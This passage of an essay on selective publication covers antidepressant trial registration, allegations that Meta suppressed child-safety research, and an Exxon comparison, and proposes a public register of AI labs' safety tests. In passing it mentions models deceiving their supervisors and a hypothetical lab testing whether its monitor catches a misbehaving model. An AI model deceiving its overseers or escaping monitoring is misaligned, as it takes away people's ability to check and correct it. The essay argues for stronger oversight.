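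### What registration changed

Public registration of trials spread after most of these drugs had reached the market. The US government opened a public online registry in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that their journals would publish only trials registered in advance. Registrations rose by 73% over five months the next year. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post basic results.

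Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals published all 15 positive trials as positive. They published seven of the 15 others (47%) with their disappointing results intact, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The published trials exaggerated the newer drugs' effect half as much as they had the older drugs' effect.

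The eight remaining trials covered only two of the four drugs. Six never appeared in a journal. The company behind the other two merged them into a single article and led with a combined result that looked positive, which it got by using a different method to handle patients who dropped out.

The researchers list no public registry number for any of the six unpublished trials. All eight unsuccessful trials that had a number appeared in a journal in some form, including the two that the company merged. We would expect this if registration makes results harder to withhold, but companies may also have registered the trials they already planned to publish. Lawsuits and bad publicity could also explain some of the improvement.

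Enforcement has been weak. By the time of the study, the US government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines for late or missing results but had not. Many journals that say they require registration still publish trials that were registered late or never.

### The allegations against Meta

A register works only if someone starts the study, and former Meta employees say the company sometimes stopped them from starting one. AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports that six current and former researchers alleged in September 2025 that Meta had used lawyers to screen, edit and sometimes veto research on children's safety in virtual reality. Two of them testified to a US Senate subcommittee. WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms* reports that Cayce Savage, who had led research on young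 users, said the company explicitly told her not to study what kinds of harm children were experiencing. Jason Sattizahn said that a teenager in Germany had told him about sexual propositions from strangers, and that his supervisor ordered the recording deleted, according to PBS's *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2025).

Meta spokesperson Dani Lever said the examples were cherry-picked, according to Techyes' *Meta whistleblowers hearing virtual reality*. That is possible, since people who bring a complaint choose which documents to show, and the same caution applies in court. Kerr (2026), *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*, reports that in August 2026 lawyers for 29 states accused Meta of covering up internal research showing that Instagram was addictive for teenagers. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan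 To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes newly unredacted court documents as showing that Meta rebuffed its staff's efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health.

If Savage is right, Meta's lawyers worked at the same stage as Google's "sensitive topics" review, before there was anything to publish. The OpenAI economists' complaints are closer to the antidepressant case, to the extent that they concern finished work.

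### How far the comparison applies to AI labs

Exxon's scientists wrote fairly candidly for other scientists, while the company ran misleading advertisements for the public. AI labs also write for several audiences, so outsiders could code a lab's technical papers, blog posts, advertisements and statements to legislators in the same way and look for a similar gap, though they would need different questions. ExxonMobil had a simple motive to deny the danger of its product, whereas AI companies often announce the danger of theirs. A researcher who counted only denials would find few, and might conclude that the labs were candid. It would be better to code separately what each document says about the risk from present models, the risk from future ones, and whether the company is on track to control them.

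Supran and Oreskes could also tell reasonable doubt from unreasonable doubt because it is known when climate scientists reached a consensus. AI researchers have not reached a consensus on how hard it will be to align superintelligence. If a lab's executives sound calmer than its researchers, an outsider can show that the two groups differ, but not which of them, if either, is misleading people.

Exxon's scientists made forecasts, as AI researchers do. In testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, Supran described later research in which he and two colleagues checked the company's warming projections from 1977 to 2003 against what happened and found them remarkably accurate. They could do this because the scientists had written down numbers and dates. Nobody will be able to score a 10% chance of extinction in the same way, since either outcome is compatible with it. But AI researchers also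 make smaller forecasts, such as how often next year's models will deceive their supervisors, and outsiders could check these if a lab kept a dated record of them.

The antidepressant studies apply more directly to AI labs, which can easily do what the drug companies did. AI safety research has no equivalent of the FDA's list, so readers cannot tell what is missing. AI experiments are also easier to hide than drug trials, because a researcher can run one in an afternoon and delete the results, while a drug trial is slow and involves hundreds of patients, doctors and hospitals.

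### How a register of safety tests would work

A register for AI could copy the rule that makes the FDA's register effective. The FDA asks companies to register only the trials they intend to rely on. A lab could likewise experiment freely but would have to register any test it wanted to cite in a system card or risk report as evidence that a model is safe.

Before running the test, the lab would send an independent body a short entry stating the model, the question, the main measure, the number of attempts, whether safeguards would be on, and what result would count as a failure. The body would record the date and publish at least the subject. It could seal dangerous details, such as the questions in a test about biological weapons, and publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed file. This is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The lab would then have a fixed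 time, perhaps 90 days, to report the result or explain why it had abandoned the test.

Suppose a lab registers 20 tests of whether its monitoring catches a misbehaving model, but reports only 12, all successful. Readers would see a perfect record if they had only the report, but the register would show them that the success rate could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. If the missing tests were like the missing antidepressant trials, of which 22 out of 23 were not positive, the rate would be about 62%. The real figure would probably be higher, because labs have more innocent reasons for not reporting results than drug companies do, such as a shortage of staff time. The register would also let readers ask the lab about the eight specific tests it left out.

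The register would also let anyone see whether the lab had switched measures, for example if it had planned to report the share of attacks its monitor caught but then led its paper with how quickly the monitor raised the alarm.

A lab could cheat by running a test privately and registering it only once the result looks good. Requiring registration before the final version of the model finishes training would make this harder, because the lab couldn't yet test that version. It could still try the test on earlier versions, so auditors would need to check some entries against the lab's computing records. A lab might also fill the register with vague entries, or object that the titles reveal its work to rivals. Sealing entries for a few months would largely address that objection. The uncollected fines for drug trials suggest that penalties alone would not be enough. It might work better if outside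 evaluators and regulators disregarded unregistered tests.

Journals can go further by offering Registered Reports, in which reviewers judge a study's question and methods and decide whether to publish it before anyone has the results. More than 300 journals offered this format by late 2021, though few leading medical journals did. The format would suit slower alignment research better than the tests a lab runs in the weeks before a release.

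A register of this kind would reveal results, but only indirectly what researchers believe. It would show their beliefs more directly if the people running each test privately wrote down beforehand what they expected, and the independent body published their predictions alongside the result. If a lab announced that its monitor had caught 95% of attacks, "as expected", readers could check whether the researchers had predicted 95% or 40%.
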